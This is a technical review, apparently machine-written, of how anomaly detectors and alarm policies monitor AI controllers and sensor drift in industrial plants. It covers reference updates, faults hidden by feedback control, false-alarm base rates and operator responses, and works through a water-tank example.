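| Detector | No update | Threshold from the past 12 hours | Reference and threshold from the past 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93.3% / 79.6% | 16.4% / 10.4% | 35.1% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 94.6% / 79.2% | 19.5% / 2.0% | 71.2% / 1.4% |
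| TranAD | 93.4% / 78.3% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 7.1% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94.1% / 80.3% | 71.1% / 3.3% | 40.2% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 68.8% / 1.3% | 16.2% / 0.7% | 5.2% / 1.2% |

Without an update, the neural detectors catch nearly every attack only because they are in alarm most of the time. NSIBF needs just a new threshold, whereas FuSAGNet also needs a new reference. GeCo needs neither, and either update makes it lose most of its detection. An operator can't tell from the false positive rate alone which update, if any, a detector needs, because both updates reduce that rate in almost every case.

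Many of the losses occur because the updates absorb attacks into the definition of normal. SWaT's longest attack lasts about ten hours and makes up about 70% of the attack time in this test, so it can fill most of a 12-hour window. When Shi and colleagues refitted the reference every hour regardless of alarms, FuSAGNet's AUC for telling attacks from normal running fell from 0.848 to 0.709. When they left the long attack out of the scoring but kept it in the data used for refitting, the same hourly updates raised the AUC of all four neural detectors by between 0.125 and 0.328.

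The updates in the table's last column include a guard against learning faults as normal. If more than 20% of the past hour's scores exceed a recent high percentile, the monitor skips the next refit of the reference. With the guard, FuSAGNet's AUC rose to 0.920, but TranAD's stayed at 0.391. The monitor can skip at most 24 hourly refits in a row, so a fault that lasts for days eventually enters the reference. Slow drift may never produce enough high scores to trigger the guard.

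To decide which detectors to update, Shi and colleagues use a check that needs no labelled attacks. It divides the recording into hours and computes:

D = median over all hours of (median score in the hour / expected score)

The expected score is the average that normal data would have if the reference were right. Medians keep short spikes from affecting the result. The recommendation is to keep the reference when D is below 3 and to consider updating it when D is above 10, with no recommendation in between. For a single signal with a clear shift, D is roughly the square of the shift in standard deviations. The replaced sensor on the tank reads two standard deviations high, so its D would be about 4, which falls in the range with no recommendation. It would have to read 6.3 cm high for D to reach 10.

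| Policy | Mean AUC, all 15 pairs | Mean AUC, 12 pairs not used to set the boundaries | Pairs improved | Pairs worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 | 0.759 | – | – |
| Always update | 0.759 | 0.747 | 4 | 9 |
| Update where the check advised it | 0.809 | 0.805 | 4 | 2 |

Updating everything was hardly better than updating nothing, because the losses almost cancelled the gains. The check indicated that eight pairs should not be updated, and all eight got worse when they were updated anyway. GeCo on SWaT lost the most, falling from 0.887 to 0.518, which is close to chance.

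The result for selective updating is less general than it looks from the averages, because three detectors on WADI account for about 97% of its net gain over never updating. The check also used the whole recording, including hours that an operator would not yet have seen when deciding whether to update. The test was a weak one for the boundaries, since no pair had a D between 1.94 and 62.5 and almost any boundaries would have led to the same decisions.

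The method transferred poorly to batch processes. Shi and colleagues tried it on recordings from a batch distillation plant, with a ten-minute window instead of 12 hours. The check advised an update for 17 recordings. Updating improved the results on five, worsened them on eight and made little difference on four. These recordings contain process faults, which resemble drift more than cyberattacks do, so the failure is a concern for using the check against drift.

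### Retraining the model

Retraining changes the residuals, so the old reference and threshold may no longer suit them. Shi and colleagues added a small trainable layer to GDN and trained it on normal HAI data, which reduced the prediction error on other normal data by 27.3%. The effect on detection depended on the reference. Average precision fell from 0.573 to 0.452 when each version used a reference fitted to its own residuals, but rose to 0.593 when both used the original model's reference.

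This may be because a more accurate model has a tighter reference, which makes small differences between the training and test recordings look large. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but it shows that a lower prediction error isn't enough to approve a retrained monitor, and that the operator has to test the model, reference and threshold together.

Full retraining also needs a long stretch of new normal data, which some methods aim to reduce. *DAICS* updates its original model with a small number of recent time steps. *iADCPS* (2025) uses incremental meta-learning, which prepares a model in advance to adapt from few examples. It simulates an evolving plant by removing devices, replacing them, or both, in the SWaT, WADI and PUMP data sets (PUMP also comes from a water system). Operators know when planned maintenance happens, just as the time of a simulated replacement is known, but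 they have no such clear starting point when a sensor slowly ages.

Refitting or retraining also relies on the new data being normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) studies detectors whose training data contain attacks. A utility that refits its monitor while an intruder is active unknowingly creates such a data set.

### Drift or anomaly?

An automatic update needs a rule for deciding whether unusual data indicate a fault or a new normal, and published rules contradict each other. Shi and colleagues' guard stops the monitor from learning when alarms become frequent. In *Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments*, Raeiszadeh, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2026) instead treat a rising share of anomalies as a reason to retrain.

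One method compares the share of anomalous records in the latest window with the share in an earlier one. A rise triggers an alert, and the method starts storing new records. If the share passes a second threshold, the method flags drift and retrains its prediction model on the stored records. If the share falls back first, the method discards the records and treats the alert as false.

On three sets of network traffic, the method reached AUCs of 89.7%, 80.7% and 83.1%, compared with 82.2%, 79.3% and 80.3% for the team's earlier method, which doesn't adapt. Adapting helped on this data, though only slightly on the second set. But an attack also raises the share of anomalies, so the method may learn the attack as normal. The tuning adds to this risk because it selects the settings that give the lowest overall share of anomalies, and a monitor that learned every attack as normal would do very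 well by that measure.

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) calls the underlying problem drift-anomaly ambiguity. During a change, the data mix features of the old and new patterns and can look like a fault, while a recurring fault can look regular enough to be mistaken for the start of a new normal pattern.

Their method, AnDri, keeps a list of normal patterns, each a short stretch of signal such as one day's water level. It works in four steps:

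1. It measures how closely each new stretch matches every pattern on the list. A stretch matches fully if its distance from the pattern is at most the mean plus three standard deviations of the distances seen in training.
2. A pattern is active if the average match over a recent window is high enough. Otherwise the method switches the pattern off but keeps it, so that last summer's pattern can return this summer.
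3. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest active pattern.
4. If no pattern is active, the method looks for a group of similar stretches in the recent window. If the group is large enough and differs from all known patterns, it becomes a new normal pattern. If there is no such group, the latest stretch counts as an anomaly.

The first stretches after a change still get high scores, because a pattern needs time to become active. AnDri can wait for a few more stretches before it reports an anomaly, which removes some of these false alarms but also delays warnings. With daily patterns on the tank, each extra stretch adds a day's delay.

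Park and colleagues tested AnDri on rainfall, road traffic, temperature and server data, and on a simulated system with many signals. On the four single-signal data sets, it had the highest AUC of seven online methods. It scored 0.82 on traffic and 0.88 on rainfall, compared with 0.75 and 0.84 for the next best. Its best F1 score on traffic was only 0.38, even with the threshold chosen after the fact.

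On the two data sets with many signals, AnDri's AUC was about the same as the best competing method's, but its F1 scores were clearly lower. AnDri scores each signal separately and then combines the results, so it can't use the relations between signals that made GeCo and PIA effective on water systems. None of the tests used data from a working industrial plant.

A more basic difficulty is that AnDri accepts a new pattern as normal if it keeps recurring, and the errors of a drifting or badly updated AI model do keep recurring. For example, after the faulty update that moves the tank's filling from night to afternoon, the new daily curve is regular and clearly different from the old one. The default window covers 20 pattern lengths, so AnDri would probably accept afternoon filling as normal within about three weeks.

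No rule that uses only the level readings can avoid this, because a utility that deliberately switched to afternoon filling, perhaps to use cheap solar power, would produce the same curve. Telling the two cases apart requires other information, such as a work order, the scheduler's version log, a second sensor or the electricity tariff. An operator who sees the new curve should therefore refit the monitor only after confirming that someone intended the change. Keeping the old reference lets the operator restore it if that confirmation later proves wrong.

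## Changes that monitoring misses or catches too late

A monitor can raise an alarm only after some signal changes. Some faults leave all the monitored signals normal, and others become visible too late to act on.

### Faults that feedback hides

A controller that holds the tank's level reading at 3.0 m hides slow drift in the level sensor. If the sensor reads 0.02 m lower each day, the true level rises by as much and the tank overflows after 75 days. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* makes the same point about a device that splits water with electric current. That paper (2026) writes the reading as

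reading = true value + sensor fault + noise

Control brings the reading to the setpoint, so on average the true value ends up at the setpoint minus the fault.

Comparing with the flow meters doesn't help much here. The tank gains 0.2 cubic metres a day from a daily throughput of 432, a mismatch of 0.05%. A flow meter that reads 1% high produces a mismatch about 20 times as large. Calibration can remove a constant meter error, but the meters would have to stay stable to within 0.05% for weeks.

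A separate high-level switch set at 4.2 m doesn't depend on the faulty sensor and would stop the pumps after 60 days. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* calls for overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. It also warns that such switches can sit idle for long periods and develop unnoticed faults, so they need regular tests. Staff can find the sensor fault sooner by measuring the level by hand, which the same guidance lists as a check on gauge calibration. If they did this weekly, the first measurement would differ from the sensor reading by 14 cm.

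Feedback also hides faults in equipment, but in that case the controller's output can reveal them. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) tested detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. In one fault, the cooling water entering a condenser suddenly changes temperature. The controllers adjust, and after about ten hours all 41 measurements are back at their setpoints. Only the command for the cooling-water flow stays abnormal.

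A PCA monitor that kept 12 of 52 components flagged 33% of the samples in the 40 hours after the fault began. That is roughly what it would flag if it detected the fault for the first ten hours and then raised only false alarms, at its usual rate of 5%. A PCA monitor with all 52 components flagged every sample, and so did the neural network.

The controllers could compensate almost completely for three other faults in the simulation. The neural network flagged 5% to 7% of samples during these faults, close to its false positive rate. The paper counts this as a strength because operators don't have to act, but it is a weakness for detecting drift, since a fault that the controllers compensate for today may leave them less capacity for the next one. The full PCA monitor flagged 15% to 27% of samples, but for one of these faults it also marked several variables as abnormal before the fault began,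 so some of its extra alarms were probably unrelated to the fault.

A system may show little visible change before control fails. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) trimmed propeller blades in steps and flew one drone 247 times. With 10% of a blade missing, the drone flew almost exactly as before. At 15% it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and at around 30% it did so consistently.

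Researchers tracked how strongly each rotor-speed reading correlated with the next. A system close to instability recovers slowly from small disturbances, which makes consecutive readings more alike. A correlation value from a drone with 15% damage was higher than one from an undamaged drone 76% of the time, where 50% would be chance. At 10% damage this fell to 59%, so a single value is weak evidence of damage. The method also needs a healthy drone for comparison, and it doesn't measure how close a drone is to losing control.

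A controller has more difficulty correcting an error in a sensor than one in an actuator, such as a pump or valve. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) simulated tampering with each in a power grid that has to hold its frequency at 60 Hz. A controller that adds up past deviations from the target eventually cancelled the effect of tampering with an actuator, but tampering with a sensor had the same lasting effect whichever controller they used.

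Learned detectors can miss quite large sensor errors even when no controller is responding to the faulty readings. *One Masked Model is All You Need for Sensor Fault Detection* (2024) added 0.2 bar to recorded readings from a pressure sensor at the HAI test plant, about a tenth of the sensor's range in the data. Two learned detectors distinguished the shifted readings from the originals with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.54. For a temperature error of half the range, the better detector reached 0.90. These errors existed only in the recording, whereas in a running plant, a controller that used the sensor would have pulled the reading back towards its setpoint.

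### Errors that a model shares with its monitor

Suppose the scheduler and its monitor use the same outdoor thermometer, and it starts to read 5 °C too high. The scheduler predicts more demand and sends in more water. The monitor also predicts more demand, so it treats the extra inflow as normal. The two can also share errors without a faulty sensor if both learned from the same two years of data.

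A short calculation shows what this costs. Say the scheduler is wrong in 1% of hours and the monitor misses 5% of those errors. An error then gets past the monitor about once in 83 days. If half of the scheduler's errors come from a cause that also misleads the monitor, and the monitor misses all of these, one gets through about every eight days:

0.5 · 1% + 0.5 · 1% · 5% = 0.525% of hours

Direct measurements of shared errors come from software rather than plant monitors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had people independently write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five AI coding agents and again found many shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues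 found that a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors were independent. A second AI model that checks the first may therefore add less protection than its own accuracy suggests.

The same problem can weaken a Simplex design, in which a backup controller takes over from the AI. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which deals with self-driving vehicles, states that the safety guarantee requires the safety layer to be independent of the machine-learning layer. Its design lets the safety layer use lane information from the machine-learning layer, and the paper proves that the guarantee still holds if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's outputs. But both use the same sensors, so a sensor fault could still cause errors in both.

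Adding alarms to one instrument doesn't help either. At Buncefield, the gauge froze and its three alarms stayed silent. The useful checks at the tank are the measured level, metered consumption and the separate switch, because none of them needs the thermometer. They protect the tank only while they stay in service, and CISA and its partners list bypassing safety processes among the risks of putting AI into OT.

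### Start-ups and other rare states

Plants spend little time starting up, shutting down or running in extreme weather, so a monitor's training data contain few examples of these states. Some developers remove those examples, as Nijsse and colleagues did with the first six hours of data from SWaT. If a plant has two six-hour start-ups a year, they take up 0.14% of the year. A monitor with a target false positive rate of 0.5% could be in alarm throughout both start-ups and still meet that target, but operators couldn't use the alarm to tell a faulty start-up from a normal one.

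The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened during a restart. No AI was involved, but the readings would have misled a learned monitor as well as the staff. An alarm for high liquid level in a distillation tower went off at 3:05 a.m. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005) reports that investigators found the level indicator then wrongly showed the level falling back towards normal from 7:30 a.m. until the explosion at 1:20 p.m. IChemE, the British-based Institution of Chemical Engineers, reports that by around noon the liquid stood at 30 m, fifteen times the normal level, while the transmitter showed 2.64 m and falling. A limit on that reading, whether set by an engineer or learned by a model, would have given little sign of the problem.

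Physical relations still hold during a start-up, so a running balance of what enters and leaves a tower doesn't need examples of past start-ups, although it does need working flow meters.

Some monitors can at least detect that the plant has entered an unfamiliar state. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) uses two statistics for this. If both raise an alarm and one then returns to normal, the pattern is interpreted as a sign that control has compensated for a disturbance and that the plant is in an operating condition missing from its history. A leak that the tank's controller makes up for would probably produce much the same pattern. The method can alert an operator to the new state, but someone still has to find the cause. Until then, it is safer to run the plant on conventional control, because nobody has tested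 the AI in that state.

### Bad advice that looks normal

An AI model can also make poor recommendations from ordinary inputs. Suppose a model recommends cleaning a filter every 20 days when every 30 would do. The pressures and flows are those of a clean filter and every cleaning goes as planned, but the plant wastes water and labour.

Checks on the model's inputs won't detect this. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision systems for landing aircraft, notes that data from outside the intended operating conditions are usually recognisable, but inputs that look normal and trigger a flaw in the model are far harder to find. Some failures can't be traced to any property of the input. Monitoring the process isn't reliable either. PIA missed most of the BATADAL attack in which a controller made wrong decisions while the reported level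 stayed in its normal band.

The remaining option is to measure results. A utility could alternate each day between the AI scheduler and the old rules, as the Google cooling trials did, and compare the electricity used. This is slow. If daily use varies by 8% after a correction for weather, and the AI wastes 3%, the expected difference reaches two standard errors only after 57 days on each:

2 · 8% · √(2/57) ≈ 3%

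That is nearly four months, and even then about half of such trials would miss the waste by chance. Monitoring cannot check advice whose outcome nobody can observe, such as replacing a bearing early, so an engineer has to review a sample of the recommendations.

### How large a change can stay unseen

Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but allows larger errors to persist, and how large depends on the test. The table compares a single-reading test with a cumulative-sum test whose allowance is 1 cm, using the tank's level readings with independent, normally distributed noise of 2 cm. For each test, it shows the constant error in the level that takes an hour to detect on average; smaller errors take longer.

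| Average time between false alarms | Single-reading threshold | Error unseen for an hour, single-reading test | Error unseen for an hour, cumulative-sum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.7 cm | 2.2 cm | 0.6 cm |
| 30 days | 9.2 cm | 3.7 cm | 0.8 cm |
| 1 year | 10.2 cm | 4.7 cm | 0.9 cm |

Cutting false alarms from one a day to one a year more than doubles the error that the single-reading test misses. The error that the cumulative-sum test misses grows by half and stays below the allowance. Both tests would perform worse if the readings depended on each other.

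Urbina and colleagues proposed judging detectors by this trade-off, with the time between false alarms on one axis and the largest undetected deviation on the other. They considered the worst case, in which a change always stays just below the threshold. If the model predicts each reading from the one before, the total deviation after n readings can be as large as:

- single-reading test: n · threshold
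- cumulative-sum test: threshold + n · allowance

For long periods, only the allowance matters in the cumulative-sum test. This bound is looser than the table because it ignores noise, which would sometimes push a real drift over the threshold.

Researchers tried a single-reading test and a cumulative-sum test on a tank in a water-treatment test plant, where an undetected error of 0.3 m in the level was enough to cause an overflow. The single-reading test prevented an overflow only at very low thresholds, which produced many false alarms. The cumulative-sum test prevented one at a threshold that gave a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That rate is a rough estimate, based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal running. The cumulative-sum test also let less error go undetected on recorded data from a large working water utility in the US.

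A better model further limits the changes that can go undetected. On the utility's data, the errors that could go undetected were smaller with models that used correlated signals than with models that treated each signal separately. At the test plant, the water's acidity could reach a damaging level undetected in under three minutes with a linear model, but this took over five minutes with the best nonlinear model.

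These experiments involved deliberate tampering, and informed attackers can conceal changes from learned detectors. Drift is not designed to avoid detection, so its effects will usually be smaller than in the worst case. However, slow drift can continue without limit if the monitor's baseline follows the process.

### Detection delay and the time left to act

An alarm is useful only if

detection delay + response time < time to harm

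Stopping the flow into the tank takes two minutes. When the scheduler overfills the tank by 1 cubic metre an hour, the 4.0 m alarm leaves five hours to do this. If a faulty update runs the pumps at full power, the level rises 3 m an hour and the tank overflows in 30 minutes. The fixed alarm sounds after 20 minutes, and a cumulative-sum test on the level reacts within about a minute and a half. But a check on the scheduler's hourly errors may not report the fault until after the tank has overflowed. The detector that needed up to 38 minutes to react to gradual sensor attacks at SWaT might also react too late.

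A late alarm often follows earlier signs that nobody dealt with properly. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the tank gauge at Buncefield had been sticking intermittently since the tank was serviced in August, over three months before the explosion, and that neither the site's management nor its contractors had responded effectively.

Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, searched systematically for cases in which an alarm works but comes too late. They used three test plants (manufacturing, chemicals and water treatment) and checked whether each plant's normal recovery procedure could still succeed after the alarm sounded. The procedure could no longer succeed in 392 of 517 attack scenarios. The median time left when the alarm sounded was between 5 and 18 seconds, depending on the plant.

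In replays of the 392 scenarios, two published detectors acted in time in 28% and 20% of cases. Many of the later detections would still count as successes in a test that scores only whether the attack was detected.

The 76% failure rate isn't typical, because the search was designed to find such cases. Two other attack-generating programs that weren't designed to do this produced late alarms in only 7% and 8% of their scenarios. The test plants also had no separate safety systems, which might have prevented harm after recovery failed. Drift usually leaves far more time to respond than these attacks did, unless feedback hides it until the controller runs out of capacity.

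General improvements helped more than either detector. Abbas and colleagues set alarms earlier, limited how fast equipment settings could change and added intermediate recovery steps, none of them tailored to particular scenarios. These changes cut the number of late cases from 392 to 111.

They also analysed the steam boiler of a working fertiliser plant, using a simulation to avoid disturbing production. In one scenario the alarm and the recovery procedure worked as designed, but the boiler still reached its emergency trip and shut down. The plant's engineers confirmed the problem, moved the triggers for intervention earlier and added regular checks that the valves needed for recovery respond.

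## False alarms and what operators do with them

An operator who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. This depends on the monitor's false positive rate and on how rare real events are.

### The base rate

Suppose a monitor on the running example's tank makes one decision every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. If each real event counts as one alarm, then:

share of alarms that are real = e · d / (e · d + N · FPR)

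Here e is the number of real events per day, d is the share of them that the monitor detects, N is the number of decisions per day and FPR is the false positive rate. With an FPR of 0.001, the monitor raises about 8.6 false alarms a day, or 864 in 100 days. If one real event occurs in those 100 days and the monitor has a 90% chance of detecting it, about one alarm in 1,000 is real. The table gives the result for other rates.

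| False positive rate | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86 a day | 1 in 9,600 |
| 0.001 | 8.6 a day | 1 in 960 |
| 0.0001 | 6 a week | 1 in 97 |
| 0.00001 | one every 12 days | 1 in 11 |
| 0.000001 | one every 116 days | about half |

Better detection hardly changes this. At a false alarm rate of 0.001, only one alarm in 865 would be real even if the monitor caught every event. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the operator would spend 144 hours over 100 days checking alarms to find at most one event.

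Security engineers have long known about this problem. Net Squared (2007), a computer-security company, illustrated it with a sensor that detects 95% of new attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.5%. If that sensor made a decision every ten seconds, as in the tank example, and there was one event in 100 days, only about one alarm in 4,500 would be real.

Koistinen and colleagues cite the view that even one false alarm in six months can be too many in an industrial plant. For a detector that uses ten-second windows, that is a false positive rate of about 0.6 in a million. They had only six days of normal data for their own detector, and they could not guarantee a rate below 0.001. A conformal threshold would need about six months of normal readings to guarantee no more than one false alarm in six months, and few plants stay the same for that long.

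### Alarms per day

A false positive rate means little without the sampling interval. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) uses the interval to convert the rate into false alarms per day. At one decision every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1% gives about three false alarms a day and 1% gives about 29. At one decision every second, 0.1% would give about 86. Blakely leaves each site to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate.

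Blakely then tested what 11 detectors could find at 0.1%, adding artificial disturbances designed to represent attacks to normal recordings from a real test loop cooled by liquid sodium and from a simulated chemical plant. One disturbance combined slow sensor drift with occasional dropouts. At the second of four severity levels, the best conventional statistical detector flagged nearly all the disturbed samples on both systems. The best neural network did so on the simulated plant but flagged only 10% on the real loop. No detector found replayed old readings on either system.

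A monitor that raises few false alarms may simply detect very little. A plain limit alarm tested on the real loop raised no false alarms, but it missed most disturbances entirely at the three lower severity levels, and its median detection rate at the highest level was 11%.

These rates are probably optimistic for a plant that changes. Blakely set the thresholds on training data and tested on the same period, and the real loop ran steadily almost the whole time. But the detection rates are per sample, so a detector that flags 10% of the samples in a disturbance may still give an operator enough warning.

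A detector's settings matter as much as the choice of detector. In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues tried 10,000 random settings of a simple range check on the SWaT data, and its precision varied from 0.13 to 0.99. Even a precision of 0.99 would not carry over to a working plant, where attacks are much rarer than in SWaT's test recording, which contains 36 in four days. Operators also cannot safely copy settings from elsewhere. Across four detectors and three data sets, the best settings for one data set did no better on another, on average, than random ones. Wolsing and colleagues conclude that determining how many false alarms are tolerable requires experiments in a real plant with the people who run it.

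Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* suggests that buyers ask which metric the supplier tuned the detector for, how the detector behaves when message timings drift for harmless reasons, and what it does in a process state it has never seen. Buyers could sensibly add a fourth question about how many false alarms a day to expect at their own sampling rate.

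### Episodes and persistence

The table at the start of this section counts every window with a false alarm separately, but an operator would treat a minute of continuous alarm as one event. Grouping consecutive alarms into episodes lowers the count without delaying the first alarm.

Grouping consecutive alarms into one episode helps mainly when false alarms come in runs. If they are independent, two in a row are so rare that grouping changes almost nothing. Suppose instead that after a false alarm there is an 80% chance that the next window raises one too, perhaps because a disturbance in the water lasts for a while. Runs then average five windows, and 8.6 false alarms a day become 1.7 episodes. About one episode in 190 is then real. However, a real fault that starts during a false episode doesn't produce a new alarm.

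Koistinen and colleagues' detector reacts only to rises in the score, so it usually raises one alarm for a brief attack but keeps raising alarms when an attack spreads through the plant. They found that many "false" alarms came just before an attack and were related to it. Excluding these reduced the number of false positives by 40%, so the count depends partly on when the person labelling the data decides an event begins.

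A persistence rule requires several alarms in a row before it notifies anyone. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.001³, and the tank would have one such false alarm about every 300 years. If they come in the runs just described, 64% of runs last at least three windows, and the operator still gets 1.1 false alarms a day. Reducing that to about one every 100 days would require a rule of 24 alarms in a row.

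If a fault is severe enough to set off every window, waiting for three windows instead of one delays the alarm by only 20 seconds, and waiting for 24 delays it by just under four minutes. The delay can be much longer for mild faults. If drift has so far raised the chance of an alarm to only 10% per window, a single alarm takes 100 seconds on average, but three in a row take about three hours.

A rule that counts alarms over a longer period handles this better. With "five alarms in the last 60 windows", the same mild drift has a 73% chance of triggering a notification within ten minutes. But runs of five or more false alarms would also trigger one, about 0.7 times a day. False alarms with a lasting cause, such as a replacement sensor that reads high, need a new reference because neither rule can remove them.

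### What alarm standards allow

The figures engineers usually quote for how many alarms one operator can handle come from the alarm-management standard ISA-18.2 and from EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of industrial equipment users. Both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, or around 150 a day, as very likely acceptable. Two every ten minutes, or around 300 a day, is roughly the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood.

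These limits are based on experience in control rooms and judgements about how long a person needs to notice an alarm, find the cause and respond. They are approximate, since a simple alarm on a familiar pump takes less time to handle than an unfamiliar one. They cover all alarms that reach the operator, real or false, from every system.

The tank monitor's 8.6 false alarms a day are only 6% of an acceptable day's total by this measure, but a utility with 50 such monitors would get 432 a day from them alone. Many plants have little room for more alarms. Zhou (2021), in *Advanced Methods for Alarm Monitoring and Alarm Flood Analysis*, writes that the number of alarms in the process industries has grown exponentially over the past decades, because computerised systems make alarms easy to add and plants don't review them properly.

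The load figures also assume that most alarms deserve a response, but a signal that is real once in 1,000 times hardly deserves one. Such a signal would fit better in a list that an engineer reviews each morning. The six-month figure makes more sense for an alarm that interrupts production. The two are therefore compatible, because they apply to alarms with different consequences.

### What practitioners report

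Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025), in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, interviewed 18 practitioners who work on protecting such systems. They wanted to know why plants seldom use AI-based detectors, although these can detect attacks. The practitioners described work that starts well before an alarm, with setting up detection, and continues after it, with coordinating the response and analysing past alarms to improve the rules.

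Many of their difficulties came after detection, especially in diagnosing the cause of an alarm. Fung and colleagues therefore propose AI tools for diagnosis and other tasks beyond detection. They list limited data collection and low trust in suppliers' technology among the barriers to adoption, and recommend interactive pilot projects in which a supplier shows how its model works. *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, an earlier poster by the same team (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), adds regulatory requirements and technical capability to the barriers.

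The study's eighteen interviews can reveal problems but cannot show how common they are across an industry. The interviews asked about protection from attacks, and people who watch for drift in an AI scheduler may have different needs. They will probably find diagnosis at least as hard, because there is no intruder to find and drift may have no clear starting time.

In other interviews, reported in *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), three participants received an e-mail for each potential anomaly and began to ignore the e-mails because of false positives. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found in *99% False Positives* that false alarms can wear out analysts who monitor computer networks for attacks and make them less responsive. The analysts want alarms to be explainable and to come with context, among other things. Handling alarms is their main job. Control-room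 operators also have a plant to run, so false alarms could affect them more, but none of these studies measured this.

A monitor loses much of its benefit when operators ignore its alarms. If it catches 90% of events and the operator checks only half its alarms, the operator responds to 45% of events. A monitor that catches only 60% would be better if its alarms were rare enough that the operator checked all of them.

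### NIST's demonstration in manufacturing

Tests with commercial products have so far produced little evidence about false alarms. McCarthy, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems*, describe an early NIST demonstration of what they call behavioural anomaly detection. They installed four products, one at a time, in a laboratory with a simulated chemical process and two robot arms serving four machining stations.

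The products detected 16 classes of anomaly. Most concerned computers and networks, including unencrypted passwords, an unknown device and changed controller firmware. A product that can detect changed firmware might also detect that someone has replaced an AI model, but the demonstration did not include model drift.

Most alerts on the manufacturing process itself came from rules that engineers had written. One rule was a static threshold that raised an alert when the temperature reached 29.0 °C. Another raised an alert when a machining station reported trouble at least five times in ten minutes, and a third when a running station had received no message about the robots' position for two minutes. In the process tests, staff set off most of the anomalies from a menu on the operator's screen, so they knew what would happen and when.

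McCarthy and colleagues report that every product performed as expected. They give no false alarm rate or detection delay, and they say the results can't be used to compare products because each went through different scenarios. The demonstration showed that the products could be installed and would respond to planned events, but a buyer would still have to find out how many alarms they raise in an ordinary month.

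### From a log entry to a shutdown

Operators can respond to an alarm without immediately taking a drastic step. The table lists the main responses at a plant where an AI model controls equipment, starting with the mildest.

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Log it for later review | Costs almost nothing | The fault continues until someone reads the log |
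| Have a person check now | Takes time and reduces trust in the next alarm | The fault continues during the check, and the person may dismiss it |
| Let the AI advise but not control | Slows operation and adds work | The operator may approve bad advice |
| Return to conventional control | Loses the AI's savings | A faulty sensor or pump remains faulty |
| Shut the process down | Loses production and adds the risks of a restart | Prevents further harm if stopping is safe, but interrupts supply |

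The right step depends on the probability that the alarm is real. Suppose an overflow at the tank would cost $20,000, a ten-minute check costs $10, a day on conventional control costs $50 in extra electricity, and a day without inflow costs $5,000. If a step would prevent the overflow, it pays when:

probability that the alarm is real · $20,000 > cost of the step

A check is justified when more than 0.05% of alarms are real, a return to conventional control when more than 0.25% are, and a shutdown when more than 25% are. At a false positive rate of 0.001, about 0.1% of alarms are real, which justifies only a check. At a rate of 0.00001, about 9% are real, which justifies returning to conventional control at once. An alarm alone justifies a shutdown only when the false positive rate falls to around one in a million, and even then the operator should prefer a cheaper step that prevents the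 same harm.

Suppose an operator checks an alarm by comparing the sensor with a hand measurement, and this check confirms 90% of real faults and clears 99% of false alarms. If the measurement confirms the alarm, the probability that it is real rises from 0.1% to about 9%. This simple check therefore helps the operator judge the alarm as much as a hundredfold reduction in the false positive rate would. However, the measurement has to be independent of the sensor that raised the alarm.

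Some faults leave no time for a check, so the system has to switch to a backup controller automatically first. An operator can tolerate more false switches if the backup is nearly as good as the AI. In the cooling trials by Luo and colleagues, an unnecessary day on the existing rules would have lost only the AI's energy saving of about 9% to 13%. An unnecessary switch could be riskier at a plant whose staff rarely use the conventional controls.

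The right response to an alarm also depends on its cause. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) reports interviews with 19 people, including engineers at steel and water plants, security experts and staff at test plants such as SWaT. The interviews confirmed that people respond very differently to attacks and to equipment faults, yet most learned detectors can't tell the two apart. Staff may shut down a whole unit at great cost if they mistake a broken sensor for an attack, or may never investigate an attack that they take for a broken sensor. With an AI model, the cause may also be a bad update, which calls for a rollback, or concept drift, which calls for retraining.

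Someone also needs the authority to act. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, delays in real incidents and exercises often happen because people aren't sure who leads the response and who may isolate control systems. The same could easily happen with drift, when the operator, the production manager and the AI's supplier each expect another to decide. A plant can settle this beforehand by naming the person on each shift who may take control away from the AI, and by assuring them that they won't be blamed for acting on a false alarm.

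### Naming the component

An operator who sees only an anomaly score of 14.2 doesn't know which signal to check first. Suppose a plant has 51 signals and checking each one takes two minutes. If one signal is faulty and the operator checks them in random order, finding it takes 52 minutes on average. If the alarm lists three suspect signals and the faulty one is among them 75% of the time, the average drops to 17 minutes, including the cases where the list omits it.

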